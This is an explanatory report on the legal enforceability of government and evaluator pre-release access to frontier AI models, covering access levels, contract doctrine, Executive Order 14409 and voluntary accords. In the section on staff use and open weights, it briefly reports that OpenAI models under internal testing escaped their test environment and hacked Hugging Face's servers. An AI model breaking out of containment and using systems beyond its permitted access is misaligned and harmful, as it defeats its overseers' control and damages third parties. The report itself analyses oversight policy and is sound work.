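# Enforceability of regulators' pre-release access rights over frontier AI models

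## Pre-release access and the remedies that could back it

Pre-release access allows a government body or another outside examiner to test a frontier AI model before the public can use it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were examples in autumn 2026. Much of this testing is voluntary, but a binding agreement or legislation may give a regulator or safety body an access right, meaning a legal entitlement to examine the model before release. Whether such a right is enforceable depends on what a court or an authority can do when a developer does not honour it, and in particular on whether anyone can delay the launch.

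Three public bodies matter most here. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the risks it tests for as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The new name in that title follows a September 2026 order by President Trump that told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, does similar work and also studies the manipulation of human behaviour, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute cannot legally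 compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act of 2024, and this role does not depend on a developer's consent.

### From finished training to release

A developer first trains a model on large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. During training, it saves successive versions of the model, called checkpoints. Outside examiners often receive a checkpoint while the developer is still adjusting the final product.

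Internal deployment usually comes next, when the company's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. The developer may then give access to a few partners, such as business customers, security firms or evaluators. Release is when people outside the developer and these partners can first use the model.

A developer can hold back one of these steps without the others. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of a new model by six weeks and also limited employees' use of it (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). By then the company had brought outside evaluators into its offices and given them "employee-like access" to its models, which is unusual. An examiner entitled only to see a model "before release" may arrive after staff have used it for weeks, and has no say over that use.

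How a model is released determines whether a late objection can still achieve anything. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can withdraw it by switching off the service, although it cannot undo what people have already done with it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters (the numbers set by training) for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and users can retrain them to remove the refusals. Open-weight models are also close enough to the frontier that examiners cannot ignore them. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

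### What examiners ask for, and for how long

An examiner needs an interface to the model, usually one that lets test software send many prompts and record the answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access, because the examiner sees the prompts and answers but none of the model's inner workings. With grey-box access, the examiner also sees some internal figures, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and may be able to retrain the model on chosen data. White-box access lets the examiner see all of the model's internal states. Deeper access makes the results more reliable, but developers limit it because it also raises the chance that trade secrets, or ways round the safeguards, will leak.

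Examiners also want versions with reduced safeguards. A public model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filter programs, called classifiers, block others, so a test of the public version may measure the safeguards rather than what the model can do. A "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, removes much of that doubt. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with such models and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

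An examination also requires documents that describe the training data, the tools and standing instructions the finished product will have, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Disclosure can be limited. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI attested to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full test reports and transcripts would have let an examiner also look for mistakes in the company's methods. Finally, the developer's staff must spend time setting up secure accounts, repairing connections and answering questions.

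Most of this list depends on the developer's continuing cooperation, which complicates enforcement. A company could leave the interface on for the whole agreed period and still frustrate the examination by withholding the helpful-only version or not replying to questions. Loose drafting makes enforcement harder still. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a 2025 code that developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, provides for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice. They propose three levels of access to fill the gap. The lowest might suit a minor update, and the highest a model whose launch depends on the test results.

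The Code is more exact about time, specifying at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Actual windows have often been much shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes Anthropic's system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reported that UK AISI had three working days for testing and CAISI had one week. According to the same card, Apollo Research, a private evaluator, declined to formally assess the model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken a significant amount of time. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports that the biosecurity evaluator SecureBio worked for eight days in April 2026. METR reported having three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025. Many developers publish no figure, so these cases may not be typical.

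A few days are enough to run standard question sets and try known tricks for getting past safeguards, but rarely enough to build tests suited to the new model, fix tests that don't work, or repeat runs until the results are statistically reliable. A short examination that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. Longer windows take more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch. Over 20 business days, the developer may also change the model so much that the examiner's results apply to a version the public never receives.

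A finding is worth more before release than after, chiefly because the developer still has all its options. It can strengthen the filters, restrict the model to vetted customers or postpone the launch. Anthropic's six-week delay gave it time to improve its classifiers for catching misuse, which it had judged not yet good enough, before the public had the model. No outside body had ordered the delay. After release, the developer of a hosted model can still add filters or withdraw it, but some misuse may already have happened. Examiners who have only the public version also learn less, since its safeguards can hide what the model can do and usage limits may prevent them from running enough tests. If the model is open-weight, a finding after release can help people prepare, but the developer can no longer recall the model.

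### The legal vocabulary

A right to inspect something before work goes ahead can come from a contract or from a statute, which is a law passed by a legislature. Suppose a homeowner wants to dig foundations beside his neighbour's old oak. She agrees to let his lorries use her drive, and in return he promises that her tree surgeon may spend two weeks examining the roots before he digs. This exchange is a contract, and it gives her the right to the examination. A tree-protection statute might also forbid anyone to dig near an old tree until an inspector has visited, whether or not the homeowner had promised anything. A contract generally binds only the people who made it, while a statute binds everyone within its scope and often names an authority to enforce it.

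Suppose he starts digging on the second day. Damages are money that the party who broke a contract pays to compensate the other. They depend on the neighbour's loss, so if the oak survives they may be little more than the fee for the tree surgeon's cancelled visits, say $600. The two could have avoided any argument over the amount by agreeing on liquidated damages, a sum written into the contract in advance, perhaps $500 for each day of examination lost.

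Disgorgement makes the wrongdoer give up his gain, however much the victim lost. If an early start saved the homeowner $8,000 on his builder's price, he would have to give up the $8,000, even though his neighbour lost only $600. A civil penalty is a fine set by statute that doesn't require a criminal conviction. The wrongdoer pays it to the state, so the neighbour would receive none of the money.

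All of these cost the homeowner money but leave him free to dig. An injunction is a court order to do or not do something, and here it would forbid him to dig until the two weeks are over. Anyone who disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and risks a fine or prison. Because a full trial may be many months away, the neighbour would ask for an interim injunction, which a court grants before trial and which American lawyers call a preliminary injunction. She would normally need to show, among other things, that she faces irreparable harm, meaning harm that money paid later could not make good. A broken fence would not qualify, but a dead oak very likely would, because no sum of money buys another hundred-year-old tree for the same spot.

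The same distinction applies to access rights over AI models. A right has damages-only backing if a developer that breaches it must pay money, whatever the payment is called, but can still release the model. It has injunctive backing if a court can order the developer to hold the release or withdraw it. The neighbour can show the judge the tree, which is an advantage an AI examiner would not have. An institute that is denied its examination loses its means of finding out whether the model is dangerous, so it may be unable to name any particular harm that the launch will cause.

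### A promise of 30 days

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises a public safety institute 30 days of pre-release access to a new hosted model, then announces on day 3 that it will launch the model the next day.

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the promised period was close to the EU Code's norm. The institute has had three days, about as long as UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. It has run its standard tests and found nothing alarming, but it has not begun the tests it meant to build for this model, and it cannot tell the public or a judge what they would have shown.

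The first question is whether the developer had a legal duty not to release the model until the examination had taken place or the 30 days had run. The developer may reply that it promised access but never promised a launch date, and that the institute can keep testing for the other 27 days while the public uses the model. The second question is whether the promise was binding or was a statement of good intentions that neither side expected a court to enforce. If the institute is right on both points, the third question is what it can obtain by tomorrow.

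## A right to examine, a duty to wait and a power to refuse

In the hypothetical case, whether the institute can object to the launch on day 4 depends first on whether the developer's promise created only a right to examine or also a duty to wait.

The right to examine is the access right already defined. A duty to wait bars the developer from releasing the model until an examination has happened or a set period has passed. A power to refuse lets an authority forbid the release because of what it finds. A duty to wait for a set period ends on schedule even if the results are alarming, so an authority needs the power to refuse if it wants to act on them.

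A right to examine, a duty to wait and a power to refuse can each exist without the others. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some US officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release, which would be a right to examine on its own. A statute that made developers announce a launch 30 days ahead but let nobody test the model in the meantime would impose only a duty to wait. Merger law imposes a similar pause on large company takeovers.

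An authority could also hold a power to refuse without a right to test, and act on intelligence reports or the developer's published results. Something close to this happened on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive based on export-control law. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit described below, the directive led to the worldwide suspension within 90 minutes of two released models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export-control law did not require an agreed examination or a waiting period before the directive.

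### Does the right imply the duty?

An institute that has only an access right, and wants a delay, has to derive the duty from the right. The argument would run like this:

1. The institute is entitled to examine the model before release.
2. Once the developer has released the model, nobody can examine it before release.
3. A party that owes someone a right must not make that right impossible to exercise.
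4. So the developer must not release the model until the institute has examined it.

This argument works against a developer that gives no access, because launching the model makes the promised pre-release access impossible. A homeowner who promised an inspection before digging, then dug without one, would be in the same position. But most disputes would involve a developer that gave some access, and in those cases the premises don't fully support the conclusion.

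Suppose the agreement provides for "access before release" but sets no minimum period. The developer opens the interface for two hours on Tuesday and launches on Wednesday. The institute could argue that two hours is too short to count as an examination, and a court might agree that the institute was owed a reasonable time. The court would then have to decide how long that is. Test periods in recent practice and in the EU Code range from three to 20 working days, so the judge would be choosing the most important term of the agreement for the parties.

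Specifying a number of days doesn't solve this if the text doesn't specify when they fall. A developer that owes "30 days of access, beginning before release" can comply by switching on the interface the night before the launch and leaving it on for a month. The promise in the hypothetical case, 30 days of pre-release access, is better for the institute because a launch on day 4 makes 30 such days impossible. But the developer promised only days of access, so it may owe something for the missing 27 days without having agreed to delay the launch.

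The argument also assumes that the developer releases the same model that the institute examined. If the institute tests a checkpoint in March and the developer trains it for another six weeks before launching in May, the developer can say that the examination took place, and the institute can answer that it never tested the released model. An agreement that refers only to "the model" doesn't settle how much a model can change before it counts as a different one.

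Finally, premise 1 may be false. Some texts give the examiner access only after the developer has notified the examiner or submitted a model. If the developer does neither, the examiner has no right from which to derive a duty. The main US federal text on pre-release access works this way.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define.

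Under section 3(a), the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Director bases the decision on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only for what it could teach about pathogens might fall outside the order. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch its errors.

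The NSA's authority to designate models has limited effect, however, because section 3(b) lets developers decide whether to start the process. Developers "would be able to" ask whether a model under development qualifies and, if it does, provide access. No clause allows the NSA to demand an unreleased model that a developer hasn't offered.

The access lasts for "up to 30 days", so two days would be consistent with the text. It comes before the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", and the developer chooses that date. The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner. The developer and the government jointly choose the other organisations that get early access, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

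Several law firms gave their clients a different end point for the 30 days. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* and Hayes, Jolson and colleagues' *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* both put the 30 days before public release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the text, describing government access followed by a narrower release to trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) follows the order's wording. Protect Democracy's complaint goes beyond it, describing the government's access as "exclusive" and as coming before any other entity has the model. The order doesn't contain the word "exclusive", and it is not clear that an outside evaluator such as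 METR would count as a "trusted partner".

The two readings could put the start of government access a month apart. Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order's wording, government access could begin as early as 1 September and would end before any partner had the model. Under the public-release reading, it could begin no earlier than 2 October, a day after partners received the model. If examiners then found a serious flaw in the second week, banks and power companies would already be using the model.

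Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Preclearance means official approval before release, so section 3 can't give the government a power to refuse. A waiting period that ends without anyone's approval is arguably not preclearance, but the framework is voluntary and section 3 imposes no waiting period. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* also concludes that, in practice, the government has no veto and developers who take part keep control of their launch dates.

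Section 5(a) of the order also preserves the authority that other laws give to federal agencies, so section 3(c) did not prevent the Commerce Department from issuing its export-control directive ten days later. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that any party can enforce in court against the United States or "any other person". The ordinary meaning of that phrase includes a developer, so the government could not rely on the order itself to sue a company that refused access. Executive Order 14409 therefore describes access that developers may choose to give and does not create a right to it, though a developer could still bind itself in a separate agreement.

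Levi and colleagues note that the order has no penalty for declining to take part, but that companies that decline may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or selection as a trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks.

### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

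Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would become licensing and slow American companies down.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full that draft, which allowed access for "up to 90 days" before release to other trusted partners and contained the same disclaimer of licensing and preclearance. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the 30-day limit and the voluntary design while others pushed to make the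 framework mandatory.

These figures were all maximums in a voluntary scheme, so the cut from 90 days to 30 shortened the longest delay that a cooperative developer could expect officials to request, but it freed no developer from an obligation. The cut still has commercial value because, as Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge, a company that takes part launches later than a rival that stays out. They also doubt that CAISI has enough staff to handle a long queue, and cite a recent three-month span in which developers released six models.

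SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the May draft's maximum as a minimum, saying it called for developers to submit models "at least 90 days" before release rather than "up to 90 days". If the text were binding, a developer that submitted a finished model on 1 June could launch it on 2 June under "up to 90 days", but would have to wait until 30 August under "at least 90 days".

### The August 2026 framework

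The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August 2026, but the White House did not publish it. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials previewed it on 4 August for invited companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about those meetings.

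Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, with unpublished weights, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Mitchell's sources understood that officials might add open-weight models later. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

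If these accounts are accurate, the framework improves on the order because examiners are more likely to see something like the final product and staff can't use the model freely during the review. But developers are encouraged, not required, to send a near-final version. The reports also don't establish whether a developer that joins must hold its launch until day 30, or what happens if it withdraws on day 10. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes a worry that companies outside the meetings might not opt in because they knew too little about the terms.

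Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, subject to exemptions. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Its complaint alleges that the executive branch is deciding which models developers may release, when and to whom, under rules the public can't see and on an unknown legal basis. Protect Democracy (2026) also asked the court to order the agencies to produce the records by 30 September, with an index justifying anything they withheld. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework. The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported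 that there was very little in them.

On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found on the framework, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of these records. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly on national security grounds, although the complaint quotes a White House official who defended keeping it private in August by saying that not everything unclassified needs to be broadcast. Another is a draft executive order of 24 May, which the government cites as the record covering the framework's legal authority. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the records.

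The remaining 28 records are emails and one letter, dated from 25 June to 17 September, informing AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared for pre-release access to a covered model. Officials were therefore vetting partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The index does not show whether a lab could have given the model to a partner that officials had not cleared. If the lab could not, the government had the power, in practice if not in law, to refuse particular recipients, though it had no declared power to refuse a release.

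### Staff use, partners, updates and open weights

A duty to wait before release leaves a developer free to use a model throughout its own company while examiners work, and that internal use can matter more than the launch. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Mitchell cites an analysis by Hugging Face that counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days. A ban on release would not have prevented the break-in. Because the employee limits reported for the August framework address an activity other than release, a statute or contract would need a separate clause to impose them.

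Staged release requires a distinction between testers and users. A security firm that receives a model to look for flaws is a tester chosen by the developer, so giving it access is not release. A bank that uses the same model to repair its own software is a user, so the model has been released once the bank has it, even if the public must wait another month. A duty tied to "public release" would not cover this stage, so a developer could sell access to hundreds of companies and still truthfully say it had not released the model publicly. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by counting back from the date of release to trusted partners.

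Updates are harder, because developers keep changing hosted models after launch, and Section 3 of the order doesn't mention them. Developers may retrain a model, connect it to new tools, let it work for longer on each task, or remove a filter without altering the model. If every change counts as a new release, a developer must wait 30 days to repair a dangerous flaw. Because new frontier models arrive every few weeks or months, as the complaint describes, a rule that strict could also keep a developer in one waiting period or another for most of the year. If no change counts, a developer can submit a modest model for examination and make it much stronger a month later. A workable rule would exempt changes that only strengthen safeguards and cover those that raise the model's score on a dangerous-capability test by a stated amount.

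Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a duty to wait is most useful for these models, and a power to refuse has little effect unless the authority uses it before publication. A framework limited to closed models therefore covers only releases that a developer could still reverse. Excluding open-weight models matters less if they remain several months behind the frontier, because examiners will already have tested closed models of similar strength. It matters more if a leading developer decides to publish the weights of its best model.

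### The clauses that can delay a launch

To delay a launch, a text must explicitly forbid release, for example by stating that "the developer shall not release the model until the examination period has ended". It must also specify when the ban begins and ends, which takes five more clauses.

The trigger identifies the models that the ban covers, and it should not depend on whether the developer comes forward. It could be the amount of computing power used in training, a score on a named test, or the developer's intention to release anything more capable than its last model. A classified threshold works badly because a developer can't check its model against a number it isn't allowed to see, and a judge would have difficulty deciding in open court whether the ban applied.

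To tie the examination to the product, a version clause should require the developer to submit the model it intends to release, along with any reduced-safeguard version the examiner needs. The clause should also list the changes permitted after submission. Any other change would require a fresh submission and perhaps a shorter second examination period. Without such a list, the parties will argue about whether, for example, six more weeks of training produced a new model.

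The minimum period needs the words "at least", a unit (calendar or business days), and a statement that the whole period must fall before release. Its length is a policy choice (one US Senate bill uses 45 days), but putting "up to" before any figure lets the developer allow less.

When a waiting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose the period is 30 days, the developer gives notice on 1 March, the examiner's accounts begin working on 11 March, and the launch is on 31 March. If the period runs from the notice, the examiner has only 20 days to test. A clause that starts the period when the examiner first has working access would move the launch to 10 April.

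The last clause covers incomplete submissions. A developer might open the interface on the first day but withhold the helpful-only model until day 25. The clause could start the waiting period only once everything on an agreed list has arrived, much as a US merger waiting period normally begins only once the agencies have a completed filing. Or it could pause the period while an item is missing. In either case, the examiner should have a short deadline, perhaps five working days, to name what is missing, and the period should run if it misses that deadline. Otherwise an examiner that disliked a model could block its release by repeatedly asking for more documents, even though it had no legal power to refuse.

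## Which access agreements are legally binding

A clause that forbids release before day 30 has little legal force if the document containing it is not a contract. In the hypothetical case, the developer could concede every point about the wording and still argue that it never agreed to be legally bound. By December 2026 no court had decided a dispute of this kind over an AI model. Based on ordinary contract law and what the parties have published, no safety institute clearly holds a binding promise of pre-release access from a frontier developer. The agreements most likely to be contracts are the ones OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 and with private evaluators in November 2026, but none of them appears to entitle a government body to test a model before release.

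### What turns a promise into a contract

US and English courts use much the same criteria to decide whether an agreement is legally binding. The parties must have intended to be legally bound, and each must give something in return (consideration). The terms must be definite enough for a judge to apply, and the people who signed must have had authority to do so.

Judges infer whether the parties meant to be bound from what they wrote and did, and the title "memorandum of understanding" doesn't settle the question. English courts presume that businesses dealing with each other mean to be bound unless they clearly say otherwise. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), the House of Lords refused to enforce a distribution arrangement for carbon paper because the parties had written that they pledged themselves in honour only. But it held that orders the supplier had already accepted under the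 arrangement were binding. By the same reasoning, a general memorandum between a developer and an institute might have no legal force even if a signed plan for testing one model is a contract. American courts also respect wording that shows the parties didn't mean to be bound. In *Empro v. Ball-Co* (1989), a federal appeals court declined to enforce a letter of intent that made the deal "subject to" a later, definitive agreement.

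An institute gives consideration, which need not be money, if it promises to test the model, share its results with the developer and keep the developer's secrets. If it promises nothing, the developer's offer of access is a gift, which the developer can generally withdraw. Under the American doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court may still enforce a promise made without consideration if the other side predictably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. An institute could argue this if it had hired biologists and built tests for one announced model. English courts have generally allowed promissory estoppel only as a defence since *Combe v Combe* (1951), so UK AISI could not base a claim on it.

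Vague terms can also defeat a claim. In *Scammell v Ouston* (1941), the House of Lords found no contract in an agreement to buy a van "on hire-purchase terms", because such terms came in many forms and the parties hadn't chosen one. A bare promise of "appropriate access" has the same weakness. Courts are more willing to fill gaps once the parties have started carrying out the agreement, so an institute that had already tested three models under the same arrangement could point to that practice.

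A signatory's authority to make an agreement matters more than usual when one party is a government. The US Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance v. Merrill* (1947) that anyone dealing with the federal government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his powers. In an access dispute, the government would be suing, but the developer might argue that there was never a bargain because the official who signed could not commit the agency. An agency can often fix this by having someone with the right authority approve the agreement afterwards.

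### Clauses that can empty a contract

An agreement may pass all of these tests and still give the institute very little. The most damaging clause lets the developer terminate whenever it likes. If the developer can leave without notice, an American court may treat its promise as illusory, meaning that it commits the developer to nothing. Courts try to avoid that result. In *Sylvan Crest v. United States* (1945), the government had ordered crushed rock for an airport under a form that allowed it to cancel "at any time". A federal appeals court read in a duty to give notice within a reasonable time, which made the contract binding.

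How much testing the institute can complete therefore depends partly on the notice period. If the developer in the hypothetical case can leave on seven days' notice and gives it on day 3, its obligations end on day 10 and the institute loses 20 days of testing. If the notice period is 30 days, the examination ends before the obligations do. Even then, a developer could give notice while the model was still in training and be free of its obligations by launch day. The institute therefore also needs a clause that keeps the agreement in force for any model the developer has already submitted or announced.

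The qualifier "best efforts" weakens a commitment less than it seems to. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a brewer had promised its best efforts to promote a beer brand it had bought, then cut the brand's marketing to improve its own profits. The court found a breach, but said the brewer did not have to ruin itself. In *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012), the English Court of Appeal similarly held an airport to a promise of "best endeavours" even though opening outside normal hours lost it money. A developer that had promised best efforts to provide 30 days probably could not justify falling short merely by pointing to a rival's imminent launch. It could still argue that a security emergency or a failed data centre excused it, though a plain "shall" would leave less room for that argument.

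Phrases such as "at the developer's discretion", "where feasible" and "on terms to be agreed" weaken an access right because they give a judge little basis for deciding whether the developer has complied. English courts will not enforce a bare agreement to negotiate, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Walford v Miles* (1992). A clause that sends every dispute to senior managers is enforceable in principle, but the developer could release the model before the managers finish their discussions.

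### The CAISI agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as enabling "formal collaboration" on research, testing and evaluation. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after public release. Neither announcement sets out a list of obligations, and "before and after" would be a poor basis for demanding a particular number of days of access before launch.

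Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, calls the memoranda "non-legally binding agreements". This is modest evidence because Jackson is a trade journalist explaining the term "memorandum of understanding", not quoting either document. The description does fit the government's language of collaboration.

CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's announcement says the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, a 2025 policy document. The new agreements cover assessments after deployment and allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. The announcement credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" and with the flexibility to respond to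 advances in AI. A developer's lawyer would quote both phrases to argue that the agreements are not binding, because a company that makes improvements voluntarily is presumably free not to make them. The announcement also says CAISI "will conduct" evaluations before deployment, which describes CAISI's work but does not commit developers to delay a launch.

NIST's announcement doesn't identify the legal form of the agreements. They may be cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which federal law has allowed government laboratories to sign with companies since 1986. Under a CRADA, the laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, to a joint research project. A CRADA is normally a contract, with consideration on both sides and a statute authorizing the official to sign. If CAISI used this form, the company could not easily claim that its commitments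 were only statements of intent.

A CRADA might still do little to delay a release. Agencies' model agreements commonly let either side withdraw on about 30 days' written notice, exclude most liability, and require disputes to go to senior officials before court. They are designed to allocate research tasks, inventions and confidential data. Launching early might breach the research plan, but only if a judge found that the plan required the company to wait.

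CAISI also could not sue on its own authority. The Justice Department conducts nearly all litigation for federal agencies, so a claim would need the support of an administration whose own executive order disclaims mandatory preclearance. In the hypothetical case, where the launch is set for the next morning, needing that support is an obstacle even if the contract is valid.

### The UK memoranda

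The UK government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI states that it is voluntary and not legally binding. The government signed similar memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. The memoranda cover economic and public-service projects as well as security research. Following *Rose and Frank*, an English court would almost certainly give effect to a statement that the parties did not intend to create legal obligations, however specific their other promises were.

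Before giving UK AISI an unreleased model, a developer would normally want a confidentiality agreement, which may well be a contract even though the memorandum is not. But the agreement's purpose is to bind UK AISI, which could then be legally obliged to keep information about the model confidential while the developer remained free to stop sending models. Proposals to give the institute a statutory right of access had not become law by December 2026.

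### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its text, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and quoted at length in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. The company first monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats. An internal team then checks that these controls work, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

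The newspaper's summary uses "must" and "mandates" for these steps, which is stronger than the accord's "should". The declaration opens with a statement of belief rather than a contractual term: "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". However, its title contains the word "commitment", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they later became law. A firm public commitment can still lack legal force, and the circumstances of the signing suggest that this one does.

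Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the government announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact that Trump compared to a constitution. Meta's chief executive reportedly wrote the draft himself, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), which suggests that the people who wrote it did not think it already created legal duties.

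Consideration is doubtful too, since the reported text contains no promise by the government in return. The companies arguably exchanged promises with one another, but that would give Google, for instance, a claim against Meta without giving a safety institute any claim. A judge would also find the phrase "robust internal controls" hard to apply.

In December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, the companies made some of the terms more definite. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. Stan (2026) reports these terms in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model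 safety’*, adding that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, so the objection about vagueness no longer applies to that promise. However, a deadline does not establish that the companies intended to be legally bound. Nor can the task force make the pledges binding by order, because it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

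Even a binding accord would give the government little access. An auditor hired by the company would examine the company's controls, and none of the four layers requires the company to wait for the auditor's report before launching a model. A company could hire its auditor on 30 December and release a frontier model on 2 January without breaking its commitments.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff are to work with access to some of OpenAI's internal systems. These agreements are much more likely to be contracts, because each side gives something substantial and both would expect a court to uphold the confidentiality and publication rules that govern the work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for the scope of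 the work, a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication.

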